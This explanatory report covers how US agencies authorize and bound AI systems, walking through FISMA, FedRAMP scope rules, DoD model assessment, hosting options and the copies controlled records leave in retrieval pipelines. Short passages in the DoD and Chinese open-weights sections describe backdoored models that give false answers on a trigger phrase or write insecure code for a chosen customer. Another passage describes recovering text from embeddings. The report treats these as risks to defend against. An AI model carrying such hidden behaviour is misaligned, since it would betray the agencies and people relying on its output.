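# Security boundaries for AI systems in US government networks: data flows, model endpoints and access to fine-tuning

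## Authorization boundaries, information categories and the parts of an AI system

A US government computer system may run only after a senior official has reviewed its risks, accepted those that remain and granted it an authorization to operate (ATO). The authorization covers a defined set of machines, software and services, and the limit of that set is called the authorization boundary. Agencies now run large language models inside these boundaries. These AI programs, trained on very large amounts of text, answer questions, summarize files and draft documents. They complicate the official's decision because users paste sensitive text into them, operators can retrain them on the agency's own records, and their behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers that reviewers cannot check line by line like ordinary code.

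The rules for drawing a boundary are older than these models, and most don't mention AI. An agency that wants to host a model therefore starts as it would with a payroll system, by asking who will authorize it and how much harm would follow if its information were leaked, altered or unavailable.

### Who authorizes a federal system

The legal basis is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014 (FISMA), which updated a similarly named 2002 law. It makes the head of each agency responsible for protecting the agency's information and systems in proportion to the harm a breach could do. This includes systems that a contractor or another organization runs on the agency's behalf, so the agency is still responsible when it rents a model from a vendor.

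FISMA leaves the procedure to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees how agencies are run, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department. OMB sets the general policy in its Circular A-130, which gives the decision to authorize a system to an authorizing official, a senior federal official or executive who takes responsibility for running the system at an acceptable level of risk. Contractors may test the system and write up the findings, but they cannot accept the risk for the government. NIST's Risk Management Framework describes the steps: prepare, categorize the system, select security controls, implement them, assess them, authorize, and monitor.

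By the time the official decides, the system's owner has assembled a package with a security plan, the assessors' report and a list of known weaknesses with dates for fixing them. The Department of Defense's *Artificial Intelligence Cybersecurity Risk Management Tailoring Guide* (DoD, 2025) describes what the authorizing official can do when a team cannot fix a high or critical flaw before deployment. The official can refuse the system, or can let it run and record the justification and the remaining risk in the list of weaknesses. Most of the guide is advice that each part of the Department may adapt, but every DoD system, AI or not, must go through assessment and authorization.

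Where the boundary falls depends largely on two definitions in A-130. Both appear in *Authorization Boundary*, an older guidance note from FedRAMP, the federal programme that assesses cloud services once so that many agencies can reuse the result. The boundary includes "all components of an information system" that the official is to authorize, and excludes connected systems that have their own authorization. Federal information is any information that the government, or someone acting for it, creates, collects, processes, maintains, discloses or disposes of, "in any medium or form". Under this definition, a question typed into an agency's chatbot is federal information, and so are the answer and the log entry that records both.

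FISMA sets apart national security systems, which include systems for intelligence work, for commanding military forces, for weapons and for classified information. The Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body, writes separate rules for these systems. Its Instruction 1253 (CNSSI 1253) governs how agencies categorize them and choose their controls. DoD applies CNSSI 1253 to all its systems, including those that are not national security systems.

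### Three ratings and a high-water mark

Categorization comes early because the choice of controls depends on it. Agencies categorize civilian systems using FIPS 199, a mandatory NIST standard from 2004. They rate each type of information on three objectives: confidentiality (keeping it from people who should not see it), integrity (guarding it against improper change or destruction) and availability (making sure it is there when someone needs it). Each rating is low if a loss would have a limited adverse effect on the agency or on individuals, moderate if the effect would be serious, and high if it would be severe or catastrophic.

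A hypothetical agency builds an assistant for its personnel office and gives it the published handbook on pay and leave, along with the records of individual employees (home addresses, grades, salaries and disciplinary history). The office's specialists ask it questions and have it draft letters. The assistant's categorization might look like this.

| Information | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
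|---|---|---|---|
| Published handbook | not applicable | low | low |
| Personnel records | moderate | moderate | low |
| The system as a whole | moderate | moderate | low |

The handbook is public, so nobody can leak it. A leak of the records could expose employees to identity theft or humiliation, and a silent change to one could cost somebody a promotion. If the assistant goes down for a day, the specialists open the files themselves, which is slow but does little damage. The bottom row takes the highest rating in each column. (A system, unlike a single type of information, can never score below low.)

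A companion standard, FIPS 200, then reduces the row to one word. It takes the highest of the three ratings, the high-water mark, as the impact level of the whole system:

max(moderate, moderate, low) = moderate.

The agency therefore starts from the moderate control baseline, the set of security controls that NIST lists for moderate systems in SP 800-53B.

The rule is simple and cautious, but it can impose stricter controls than some objectives need. Suppose the agency adds the files of undercover employees, who could be killed if they were exposed. Confidentiality rises to high, and the whole system moves to the high baseline, which has stricter requirements for backup sites and rapid recovery, even though an outage is no more harmful than before. NIST lets agencies relax controls that serve only a lower-rated objective if they justify doing so. CNSSI 1253 avoids the problem by keeping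 the three ratings separate. A DoD version of the original assistant would stay at moderate for confidentiality, moderate for integrity and low for availability, and its controls would be selected separately for each objective.

These ratings depend on how the system is used, so the same software can have different ratings elsewhere. DoD notes that AI systems can supply timely information to forces in operations, which would raise the availability rating. Ratings can also become outdated. DoD recommends that system owners examine an AI system's outputs, at least at every re-authorization, to see whether it now handles new types of data or belongs at a different impact level. With the personnel assistant, a single employee's posting may be unremarkable, but an answer that counts postings across ten thousand records could reveal how many people work in an office whose size the agency does not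 disclose. DoD wants data security plans to consider this risk of aggregation, and leaves the decision to re-categorize to the authorizing official.

### Controlled and classified information

Federal rules partly determined the moderate rating for confidentiality. Personnel records are usually controlled unclassified information (CUI), which is unclassified information that a law, regulation or government-wide policy requires the government to protect. Tax data, many law-enforcement files and some technical drawings of weapons are also CUI. Executive Order 13556 created the category in 2010 to replace the many different labels agencies used, such as "for official use only", and the National Archives keeps the list of what it covers. Under the regulation that implements the order, a federal system that holds CUI must have a confidentiality rating of moderate or higher.

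Classified information is a different matter, and CUI is not its lowest rung. Executive Order 13526 sets three levels according to the harm to national security that an official could reasonably expect from disclosure:

- Confidential, where disclosure could cause damage.
- Secret, where it could cause serious damage.
- Top Secret, where it could cause exceptionally grave damage.

To see classified information, a person must have a clearance at the right level and a need to know the particular information. Sensitive compartmented information is classified information that concerns intelligence sources and methods. It is subject to additional restrictions but is not a fourth classification level. Only people whom the government has cleared for the specific compartment may see it.

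The rules for protecting CUI depend on whether a system does the government's work or a contractor's own. Federal systems use controls from SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of more than a thousand controls and enhancements, covering subjects from access and audit to physical locks. Contractors' own systems follow SP 800-171, a shorter set of requirements that NIST derived from the moderate baseline by keeping the controls relevant to the confidentiality of CUI. The second revision of SP 800-171 has 110 requirements, and the third, from 2024, consolidates them into 97. The contract determines which revision a contractor must follow.

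Which standard applies depends on whether a company runs the system for the agency or for its own work, not on who owns the servers. If a company hosts the personnel assistant for the agency, the assistant is a federal system and SP 800-53 applies, even in the company's own data centre. If another company receives CUI drawings under a contract to build a part, and its engineers use a model on its network to summarize them, that network is the contractor's system and SP 800-171 applies, even if both companies run identical software.

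DoD also has a scale for cloud services, called Impact Levels (IL). Despite the similar names, these are separate from the low, moderate and high impact levels of FIPS 199.

| Level | Information the service may hold | What it takes |
|---|---|---|
| IL2 | Public information and other unclassified information of low sensitivity | A FedRAMP authorization, which DoD accepts through reciprocity |
| IL4 | CUI and other non-public unclassified information | FedRAMP controls plus additional DoD controls |
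| IL5 | CUI that needs stronger protection, and unclassified national security systems | Further DoD controls and stronger separation from other customers |
| IL6 | Information classified up to Secret | Controls for classified systems and a connection to the Secret network |

DoD merged the former Levels 1 and 3 into adjacent levels. Top Secret information is above the highest level on the scale. The Defense Information Systems Agency, which runs much of the Department's shared network, issues a provisional authorization for a cloud service. The official responsible for a particular use can build on that authorization when granting an ATO, but it does not replace the ATO. An AI system for CUI may run on an IL5 service, but someone must still accept the risk of the system that an office builds there.

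### Two changes of name

In September 2025 President Trump ordered that the Department of Defense could also call itself the Department of War, but Congress has not changed the legal name. *Competing defense bills emerge* (Cole, 2026) reported in December 2026 that neither chamber's final version of the annual defense bill includes the change, though Republicans in both had voted for it earlier. Newer documents may therefore use either name for the department, while statutes and older guidance keep "Department of Defense" and "DoD".

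The other renaming is of AI itself. The White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), Executive Order 14434 of September 29, 2026, directs the executive branch to use "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of the old terms. The operative clause, quoted in Inside the Suits' *The government stops saying AI* (2026), covers correspondence, public communications, websites, reports and policy documents.

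AI companies generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical intellect beyond human ability. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) quotes the order's much broader definition of "Super Intelligence", which covers the technologies that section 9401(3) of title 15 of the US Code already defines as artificial intelligence. These include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. A program that sorts incoming mail can therefore be "Super Intelligence" in a federal document, so the term doesn't indicate how capable a system is or how strictly an agency must protect it.

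The law firm Wiley explains in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) that the order also applies only going forward, and leaves statutes, regulations, contracts and earlier documents unchanged until someone amends them. The June executive order published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) therefore keeps its title. The definition may still change, because the president's science adviser had 60 days to draft a legal definition of the new term, a period that ended on November 28, 2026, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*. The old definition governs until Congress enacts a new one.

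In the meantime, both vocabularies are in use. The State Department extended the new wording to emails, speeches, websites and official titles but left legal language and historical records unchanged (DiMolfetta and Heckman, 2026, *State Department orders ‘super intelligence’ wording across all official communications*). Giella found agency pages that switch between the terms from one paragraph to the next. Anyone searching for current requirements therefore has to try both terms.

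NIST's work on AI controls is the case most likely to confuse readers of security documents, because its name has changed. The work takes the form of overlays, which are published adjustments to a control baseline for one kind of system. On October 20, 2026, NIST renamed the project from "Control Overlays for Securing AI Systems" (COSAiS) to COSIS, according to its project page, *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems*. Earlier drafts keep the old title. The project's scope is unchanged and still includes protecting specific components such as training data, model weights and configuration settings.

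### The parts of a hosted model

Users see the personnel assistant as a text box, but it consists of several components, each of which can hold or expose the agency's information in a different way.

The base weights are the numbers that the developer's original training produced. They are stored in large files, and anyone who copies those files has a copy of the model. An adapter is a small set of extra weights trained for one purpose and attached to the base. For example, one table of base weights with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns holds about 16.8 million numbers. A common method, low-rank adaptation, leaves that table unchanged and trains two smaller ones, of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096, whose product the software adds to the original. Together they hold 65,536 numbers, about 0.4% as many. An agency can therefore keep one base model and give the personnel office and the legal office an adapter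 each.

The inference server is the software, and the machine it runs on, that loads the weights into memory and computes answers. The inference endpoint is the network address and interface through which people or other programs send inputs to the server and receive outputs. Many users can reach the endpoint without access to the server or the files it uses.

A retrieval index is a searchable store of the agency's documents. Software builds it by cutting the documents into passages and turning each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, so passages on similar subjects have similar lists. The index commonly also keeps the passages' text, which makes it another copy of the records. The training pipeline consists of the programs and machines that prepare examples, train the model, test the result and save it. Logs record who used the system and what it did. Depending on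 the settings, they may also contain the full text of questions and answers.

DoD groups these parts into two layers, the AI model and the infrastructure layer. The infrastructure layer hosts the model, supplies computing power, monitors for attacks and "acts like a security wrapper" around the model. A model does not get its own ATO because DoD treats it as technology below the level of a system. Instead, a team assesses the model and adds the evidence to the authorization package of the infrastructure that will host it. If the office later moves the same weights to another host, it can reuse the assessment, but the new host needs its own authorization. Training also needs authorized infrastructure, with controls on what enters it and what moves from there into daily use.

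The model may inherit some protections from its host, such as monitoring or the control of user accounts. DoD wants the model's developers to know exactly which protections it inherits, because a team that wrongly assumes the host handles a risk will not address it themselves.

### Querying, retrieval and fine-tuning

An agency can supply its own information to a model by putting it in a prompt, letting software look it up, or training the model on it. These methods differ considerably in what they change inside the system and what stays there afterwards, even though the output may look the same.

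| Operation | What it changes | What it can leave behind |
|---|---|---|
| Querying | Neither the weights nor the index | Saved conversations and log entries |
| Retrieval | The index, when someone adds or removes documents; never the weights | Passages in the index, and copies of them in prompts and logs |
| Fine-tuning | The weights, or an adapter | The new weights or adapter, the training examples, and copies saved partway through training |

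In a plain query, a specialist pastes an employee's record into the text box and asks for a letter. The server processes the text and produces an answer without changing the model's weights. The model will have no access to the record tomorrow unless the software around it has saved the conversation and feeds it back in.

With retrieval, the specialist types only the employee's name and the question. The software searches the index and copies the best-matching passages into the model's input, and the model answers from them. The model processes this input as it would any longer query, but the agency now maintains a standing store of records, and someone must decide which passages each user's questions may draw on.

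To fine-tune a model, the agency assembles examples, such as several thousand past questions and the letters specialists wrote in reply. The pipeline then adjusts the model's weights, or trains an adapter, until the model's output is closer to those letters. Fine-tuning works well for teaching a house style or a fixed format, but poorly for storing facts that change.

Suppose the personnel office finds it has recorded an employee at the wrong grade. If specialists paste records in by hand, they paste the corrected one next time. If the assistant uses retrieval, someone replaces the passage in the index, and the next search finds the right grade. But if the wrong grade was in the training examples, the fine-tuned weights may still reproduce it, and they contain no separate record for that employee that a clerk could correct. The dependable remedy is to fix the examples and train again from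 the original base weights.

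## Where the boundary runs around a hosted model

When the personnel office retrains its assistant, it replaces a file of weights and may leave every server, account and network rule unchanged. DoD and FedRAMP both treat that file as part of a larger service, but they draw the service's boundary differently. An agency that relies on either boundary needs to know what falls outside it.

### DoD authorizes the host and assesses the model

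DoD puts a model through a review called Assess Only instead of giving it its own ATO. The team works out which security requirements apply to the model, adapts them and tests the model against them. An assessor then reviews the results as part of the host's package before the authorizing official decides.

The evidence should show where the office got the model, how its developers trained it, what the security scans and tests found, and what has changed since. It should also include a software bill of materials, a list of the software's components. If a system reaches the official without enough evidence, DoD allows only a limited authorization with conditions, and the team must record the gaps in its list of weaknesses.

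The host might be a server in the agency's own building, a commercial cloud, a weapon or a small device in the field. Each has its own security requirements, but the model goes through the same kind of review for all of them. This makes it fairly easy to add or swap models. If the personnel office wants a second model to translate letters into Spanish, for example, the team assesses it and files the evidence, and the existing authorization to operate (ATO) typically remains valid. The authorizing official makes the final decision, and DoD expects a new authorization if the system's risk has changed. Another DoD office can reuse the same evidence if it fits that office's purpose.

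The arrangement is weaker at catching problems in the weights. A vulnerability scan looks for known software flaws, so it can find an unsafe library packaged with the model but not a model trained to give a false answer whenever a certain phrase appears. DoD requires teams to test the model's performance and wants officials to consider the results, but it does not make officials responsible for performance. It also concedes that there is "no one-size-fits-all answer" to how much evidence is sufficient. The July 2025 edition of its guide added lists of controls to consider for models, but each team chooses which ones apply, so two offices could approve the same model on very different evidence.

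A model's risk also depends on what its host lets it do. A model that drafts letters for a human to check might be harmless, while the same weights could do serious damage with permission to change payroll records. DoD addresses part of this risk by requiring a security agreement for any connection between the AI system and a system outside its boundary. The agreement sets out what the AI system may do there, partly so that network defenders don't mistake its activity for an attack. Within the boundary, DoD calls for due diligence whenever a team adds a model but doesn't prescribe a particular test, so a team could file an old assessment without testing the model against its new permissions.

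One detail in DoD's lists suggests how easily both reviews can miss a problem. For deployed systems, the lists assign the response to information spills (sensitive data ending up where it should not be) to the infrastructure layer, not the model. But if an employee fine-tunes a model on files that should never have been on the system, the weights may contain some of the spilled information, and cleaning the disks that held the training files would not remove it from them.

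### What a cloud provider must include

FedRAMP currently offers two types of assessment. Rev5, the older type, relies mainly on documented plans. FedRAMP 20x, which the General Services Administration announced in March 2025, relies mainly on measured results, such as automated checks of a service's configuration. Rev5 status is expected to end at the end of 2028, according to *Time for a Change*, an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring.

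Since May 2026, FedRAMP has called its approval a certification and has replaced the low, moderate and high labels with classes that run from A, for minimal assurance, to D. The statute and older documents call a "FedRAMP Certified" service FedRAMP authorized. The change doesn't affect the agency's ATO, which is a separate decision.

For both types, FedRAMP's *Minimum Assessment Scope* (2026) sets out what the provider must submit for assessment. It is part of the Consolidated Rules for 2026, which FedRAMP released in June. The provider must include everything, including staff and procedures, that is likely to handle federal customer data or affect its confidentiality, integrity or availability. The provider must also document how information flows through the service and how sensitive each part is.

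The rule has applied to new 20x certifications since July 4, 2026, and will apply to new Rev5 certifications from January 1, 2027. Providers already certified must comply by their first independent assessment that starts after January 1, 2027. Until then, an agency may receive documents that describe an older kind of boundary.

The web application and inference server of a rented chatbot clearly belong in the assessment, because every prompt passes through them. So do the weights in use, because they determine what the service does with the prompt. The vendor's training machines are a harder case. If they process only public text, they never handle the agency's data, but an attacker who tampered with a new model there could corrupt every letter the assistant drafts. Whether the training machines belong in the assessment depends on whether such an effect is "likely", which FedRAMP (2026) defines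 as "a reasonable degree of probability based on context". The provider makes that judgement first, and the assessor can challenge it.

"Federal customer data" is a narrower term than "federal information", the older term in OMB's Circular A-130. FedRAMP defines it as what an agency or its users upload, store or otherwise supply to the service, which includes prompts. The definition excludes account information, telemetry, analytics and other metadata that the provider generates, such as a count of prompts sent. A model's answer fits the definition less clearly because the service produced it, although it may count once a user saves it. The answer is federal information under A-130 either way. FedRAMP notes that a contract can require the provider to protect more than the definition covers, or give the agency ownership of usage data. An agency that wants certainty about answers and logs can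 therefore specify their treatment in the contract.

Metadata has to be included in the assessment only if it meets the same test as everything else. A record of server response time would rarely meet it, but an automatically generated chat title, such as "Removal letter for Denver analyst", probably would, because it repeats part of what the specialist typed.

Many cloud services depend on other companies' services for storage, search or monitoring. If one of these could affect customer data, the provider must document how and why it uses that service and what it does to limit the possible harm. FedRAMP (2026) records in its changelog that the product pages on its Marketplace, the public catalogue of cloud services, have listed these third-party resources since November 2. The pages separate certified resources from uncertified ones, so an agency can check for possible weaknesses before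 it signs a contract.

FedRAMP does not cover software that a vendor delivers for an agency to install and run on its own machines. If the personnel office uses a desktop app to reach its chatbot, the agency has to do its own assessment of the app, even though the chatbot service is certified.

### The rule on training that disappeared

FedRAMP published two public drafts before this text. The first, *RFC-0004 Boundary Policy*, came out in January 2025 and still used the language of boundaries. *RFC-0005 Minimum Assessment Scope Standard* replaced it in April 2025 and shortened the text from about six pages to two.

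| | January 2025 draft | April 2025 draft | Rule of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information covered | Federal information | Federal information | Federal customer data |
| What the provider must include | Whatever handles the information or directly affects its security | Whatever handles it or is likely to affect its security | Whatever is likely to handle it or to affect its security |
| Software on agency machines | Included if customers need it to use the service | Outside | Outside |
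| Reusing agency data to train shared models | Forbidden unless the agency opts in or grants access | No rule | No rule |

The last row matters most for AI. Under the January draft, a provider could not reuse federal information for shared purposes unless the agency specifically opted in or granted access to it. The draft expressly applied this rule to machine learning models trained on federal information. A vendor could not have used the personnel office's letters to improve its general model and then sold that model to other customers, unless the office had agreed.

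The April draft dropped the rule, and it does not appear in the current Minimum Assessment Scope or its accompanying definitions. FedRAMP attributed the shorter draft to public feedback and to restrictions on issuing significant new guidance, but did not discuss this deletion.

Under the current text, a vendor that trained a model on agency records would still have to include its training machines in the assessment, because they would be handling federal customer data. The assessor would then check how well the vendor protected those machines. But the text does not forbid the training, so a prohibition has to come from somewhere else, usually the contract. In April 2025, OMB's Memorandum M-25-22 told agencies to prohibit vendors, in their AI contracts, from using non-public agency data to train public or commercial models without the agency's explicit consent.

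FedRAMP kept a related condition for AI services that want to move up its queue. Under criteria that took effect in August 2025, FedRAMP (2025) gives priority to conversational AI services that federal workers would use routinely. The provider must guarantee that model information from training on a customer's data will not leave that customer's environment without permission. It must also:

- offer business features such as single sign-on and access based on a user's role
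- show demand from at least five large agencies, or have a recommendation from the government's Chief Information Officers Council
- sell through a government-wide purchasing schedule
- be able to meet the 20x requirements within two months of acceptance.

Providers that meet these criteria get extra help and faster treatment. A provider that applies through the ordinary process doesn't have to meet them, so an agency cannot assume that every certified AI service comes with the guarantee about training.

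### Why the agency's boundary is wider

A FedRAMP certification covers the provider's service, while an ATO covers the system the agency builds with it. For the personnel assistant, that system could include the agency's login service, the specialists' laptops, a connection to the personnel database and the settings the office has chosen. FedRAMP stated in the April 2025 draft that an agency's boundary "will always include additional resources" like these.

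The boundary also extends further in the other direction, to the underlying services. The January draft gave the example of an application that runs on another company's certified cloud platform. The application's provider does not have to show how the platform wipes its storage media before disposal, though it may have to show how it wipes its own engineers' laptops. The agency has to consider both, because its data will be on the platform's disks.

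FedRAMP (2026) requires agencies using a certified service to complete their own ATO and review the provider's guide to secure settings, and advises them to consider the third-party resources that the service uses. Agencies may ask for clarification, but they may not require information beyond what FedRAMP requires unless the agency's head or a delegate finds a demonstrable need and notifies FedRAMP.

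Without the restriction, dozens of agencies could each send a vendor a different questionnaire, and the shared assessment would save no work. But the standard package may contain little about a model's behaviour, and an authorizing official may need a senior colleague's approval to require the vendor's results from tests for hidden instructions or planted responses. The official can also have agency staff test the service, since the rule concerns what agencies may require from providers.

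### Four ways to host a model

How much of the system an agency controls depends on where the model runs. The table shows the usual division, which a contract can change.

| Arrangement | Weights | Endpoint | Logs | Updates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI vendor's FedRAMP service | The vendor holds them | The vendor runs it; the agency manages accounts and settings | On the vendor's systems, under retention settings the agency may control | The vendor decides which models to offer and when |
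| Government cloud region | The cloud company holds them, often under licence from the developer | The cloud company runs it; the agency sets permissions and network rules | The agency can keep its own; the cloud company keeps operating records | The cloud company adds and retires models; the agency picks from its catalogue |
| Isolated classified region | A copy stays inside the region | Reachable only from the classified network | They stay inside the region | Someone must bring each new version in through a controlled transfer |
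| Open weights on agency hardware | The agency holds them | The agency runs it | The agency holds them | The agency decides |

**An AI vendor's own service.** On April 27, 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced a FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization for ChatGPT Enterprise, which staff use directly, and for the API agencies use to build its models into their own software. OpenAI runs the models and the servers. Agencies can review the assessment's scope, the supporting evidence and the division of responsibilities in OpenAI's online portal, but each must still make its own authorization decision. FedRAMP lists the service's type as "20x Pilot", a label it began showing in October to distinguish pilot certifications from full ones. In November, FedRAMP celebrated the first full 20x certification at Class C.

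The government version of such a product can differ from the commercial one. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* warns that models and features may arrive at different times, so a commercial launch announcement does not necessarily apply to agencies. An agency controls how long conversations are kept through its workspace's retention policy, even though it does not own the machines that store them. FedRAMP does not impose a universal 30-day deletion period.

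The agency has less control over updates. FedRAMP's *20x Class A Related Rules* (2026) require providers to send agencies a report every three months summarizing "transformative" changes, meaning those that could substantially alter the service's risk. An agency that read only these reports might learn of a change weeks after its staff began using it. Whether a new model should trigger a new authorization decision is a separate problem, which also arises when the agency makes the change itself.

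Large cloud companies run separate data centres for government customers, grouped into government regions, and offer models from several developers there. In April 2026, the consultancy Precision Federal (2026) listed Microsoft's Azure OpenAI Service and Amazon's Bedrock as available in such regions at FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5. It also advised buyers to check that a particular model is available before designing a system around it, because Azure's government catalogue lags behind its commercial one. The list is only a starting point, since the approvals that count are those in the FedRAMP Marketplace and in DISA's provisional authorizations.

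Even within one cloud, the agency's share of the security work depends on which model it picks. Google Cloud offers more than 200 models and explains that FedRAMP certification covers the services that run them, not the individual models. For Google's own Gemini models and for partner models from Anthropic, Google provides the infrastructure and the continuous monitoring that FedRAMP requires. If a customer chooses an open-source model, Google is responsible for authorizing the infrastructure and the software containers it supplies, while the customer is responsible for the model's security. If the customer installs a model on cloud machines it has set up itself, the customer's own ATO must cover those machines and their monitoring.

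This is close to DoD's split between host and model, but it has no equivalent of the Assess Only review. An agency could run an obscure open model from the catalogue on a High-authorized service and wrongly conclude that someone had checked the weights to the same standard.

In an **isolated classified region**, the cloud company runs a copy of its service on a network with no ordinary connection to the internet. The agency gets a managed endpoint, and its prompts stay at the right classification level. Because updates must cross into the isolated network, the models there can fall further behind the commercial versions. Vendor engineers outside the region also cannot simply log in to fix a fault.

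**Open weights on agency hardware.** Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. An agency can run these models on its own servers, where no vendor can change the model or read the logs. The agency must then patch the inference software, watch for attacks and diagnose the model's failures. It needs its own ATO but usually no FedRAMP certification. According to FedRAMP's *RFC-0032 Offerings By Government*, certification is generally unnecessary even when one agency offers a cloud service to others, because a government-run service must already have an agency ATO. In November 2026, FedRAMP announced a pilot for government-run services under a new label, Class G.

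A vendor's service would probably be the easiest to run well for the personnel assistant, unless the office needs a version that never changes without its consent. An office with few engineers gains little from owning the logs if nobody has time to read them.

### Features that the authorization leaves out

A product can be authorized while some of its features are not. Google Cloud's *Deployment guidance for Gemini for Government*, last reviewed in April 2026, lists each feature's status separately for FedRAMP High and IL4. Document upload and model selection were approved at both levels. Google's research agent, no-code agent builder and image generator were approved at FedRAMP High, but Google had only submitted them for IL4. Model Armor, which screens prompts and answers for attacks and sensitive data, was also authorized at High but not yet at IL4. A DoD office at IL4 would have had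 to do without that safeguard or accept the risk of using it before it was authorized.

Google divides the features that have neither approval into two groups. Features in the first group are available by default, and administrators may need to switch them off by hand. They include certain agents, generative features and ways of "grounding" answers in outside sources. Google's compliance package enforces other restrictions, such as keeping data in the United States, but does not block these features. Administrators cannot switch off features in the second group, which include some data connectors and analytics functions. Customers can ask Google's sales team to remove certain agents. For the rest, the last step in Google's deployment instructions is to train staff not to use them.

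Training staff is a weak safeguard here. A specialist in a hurry may see a button that connects the assistant to another data store and reasonably assume that the agency approved it along with the rest of the product. The authorizing official can accept that risk, but should first review a list of the features that remain available. The list needs regular checks because a vendor can add features after the official has signed.

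### Chinese open weights

Agencies and their contractors are free to run any published model, so they have to decide whose models they should use. Chinese companies publish some of these models, and an official has to weigh the advantages of using one against the risks of relying on a developer in a rival country.

An agency that ruled out Chinese models would have fewer open-weight models to choose from. If none of the others did the job well, it might have to accept a weaker model, or rent a closed one and give up control of the weights.

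One concern about Chinese models is that prompts will reach China. This risk is serious when someone uses a Chinese company's website, but much less so when an agency runs downloaded weights on its own servers and blocks outgoing connections. The weights are only numbers and cannot send data anywhere unless the software around them allows it.

The other danger is that the developer has trained the model to behave badly in rare circumstances, such as by writing insecure code for a particular customer. Blocking network access does not help with this, and testers could easily miss a behaviour that appears only after an unusual prompt. Weights from any country could have this problem, so a ban based on origin would not remove the danger, though it would exclude developers over whom a rival government has leverage. DoD already tells its offices to seek products free of adversary influence, to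 a degree that matches the sensitivity of the mission. That gives an official grounds to refuse a Chinese model for weapons work while perhaps allowing one to sort public comments.

A general ban would be simpler to apply than case-by-case judgement, but contractors might not know when they were breaking it. A contractor could buy a coding tool from an American company that runs on a Chinese model. To enforce a ban, agencies would have to make suppliers disclose the base model in each product and any later fine-tuning. DoD's review already calls for a model's source and training background, while FedRAMP's scope rule does not specifically require suppliers to disclose either.

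## How controlled information moves through a request

An agency's records reach a model by much the same route regardless of who trained it, and they leave copies along the way. Suppose Dana, a specialist in the personnel office, uploads a six-page memo proposing to suspend an employee named Lee for misusing a travel card. The memo includes Lee's home address and a medical explanation for the spending. It is controlled unclassified information (CUI), and each page has a "CUI" banner at the top.

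Four controls from NIST's SP 800-53 cover most of what happens to the memo next:

- AC-4, information flow enforcement: the system applies the agency's rules on where information may go, both inside the system and between connected systems.
- SC-7, boundary protection: the system monitors and controls traffic at its outer edge and at important points inside.
- CA-3, information exchange: the agency approves each exchange with another system and sets the terms in an agreement.
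- SC-28, protection of information at rest: the system keeps stored information confidential and unaltered, usually through encryption.

The table follows the memo from upload to answer. (The audit log, which may hold yet another copy, has its own requirements.)

| Step | What the system holds | Who can read it | Marking | Main controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | The original file | Dana, colleagues with permission, storage administrators | CUI banner, repeated in the file's metadata | AC-4, SC-28 |
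| Splitting | About a dozen passages, sometimes in temporary files | The indexing program and its administrators | A CUI label stored with each passage | AC-4, SC-28 |
| Embedding | A list of numbers for each passage | Whoever runs the embedding model | The passage's label | SC-7, and CA-3 if the model is in another system |
| Index | The numbers, the text and an access list | The search service and its administrators | The label, beside each entry | SC-28 |
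| Retrieval | The best-matching passages, briefly in memory | The person asking, if the search applies that person's permissions | The passages' labels | AC-4 |
| Prompt | The question, the passages and the office's standing instructions | The application and the inference server | CUI if any part is CUI | AC-4, SC-7 |
| Inference | Intermediate numbers in the server's memory | Server administrators | A notice covering the whole system | SC-7, and SC-28 if anything reaches a disk |
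| Cache | Reusable intermediate numbers, or whole answers | Server administrators, and any user who gets a cached answer | The label of the original request | AC-4, SC-28 |
| Answer | The draft and the saved conversation | Dana and anyone she sends the draft to | CUI if it contains CUI | AC-4, SC-28 |
| Abuse-monitoring copy | Some or all prompts and answers | The vendor's reviewers, if the feature is on | The label of the original request | CA-3, SC-28 |

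### From the file to the index

Anyone who opens a memo marked as controlled unclassified information (CUI) can see its banner. But when software splits the memo into passages, a passage from the middle of a page doesn't include the banner. Where marking every item is impractical, the federal CUI regulation lets an agency warn people in another way, such as with a notice at login. A person can follow that notice, but a program that enforces AC-4, the NIST control on information flow, can't act on it. The splitting software should therefore store the memo's CUI label with each passage, along with the list of people who may read the memo.

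An embedding model then converts each passage into a list of numbers, called an embedding. If the software cuts the memo's roughly 3,000 words into 300-word passages that overlap by 50 words, it produces 12 passages, and a common type of embedding model gives each one 1,536 numbers. At four bytes per number, the embeddings take up about 74 kilobytes, which is roughly four times the size of the text and more than enough space to hold the memo's contents.

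Embeddings of CUI passages are still CUI even though people can't read them, because CUI status depends on the information and not on its format. In 2023, John Morris and colleagues at Cornell University trained a model to turn embeddings back into text, and it recovered 92% of 32-token passages (about two dozen words each) exactly. Longer passages are harder to rebuild word for word, and the method requires access to the same embedding model. But an attacker may need only a name and an accusation. Someone with a copy of the index could also test guesses by embedding "Lee misused a travel card" and checking whether any stored entry is unusually close. The safe course is to give each embedding the same label as its passage.

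Most indexes store the text alongside the embeddings, so this matters mainly when a team wants to move only the embeddings, perhaps to an outside search service or a test machine. FedRAMP's *Authorization Boundary Guidance* (2021), now mainly of historical interest, put a cloud provider's development and test environment inside the boundary if it used federal data. The rule is still sensible for a test machine that holds a copy of an index.

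The location of the embedding model matters too, because it receives the full text of every passage. In mid-2025, Microsoft offered three embedding models in its Arizona government region but only one in Virginia. A developer who wanted a model missing from Virginia might call the commercial version, which would send the whole memo outside the boundary. An SC-7 rule that blocks the commercial address would prevent this.

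Encryption under SC-28 protects the index if somebody steals a disk or a backup, but it does little against a stolen administrator's account or a search service that decrypts passages for anyone who asks. If Dana deletes the memo, the system must also remove the passages, embeddings and cached answers derived from it, and the backups must eventually expire.

### From the question to the answer

A week later, Dana asks the assistant to draft the decision letter. The application puts the retrieved passages in a prompt with her request and the office's standing instructions. The prompt now contains CUI, so the application may send it only to an inference server the agency has approved for CUI.

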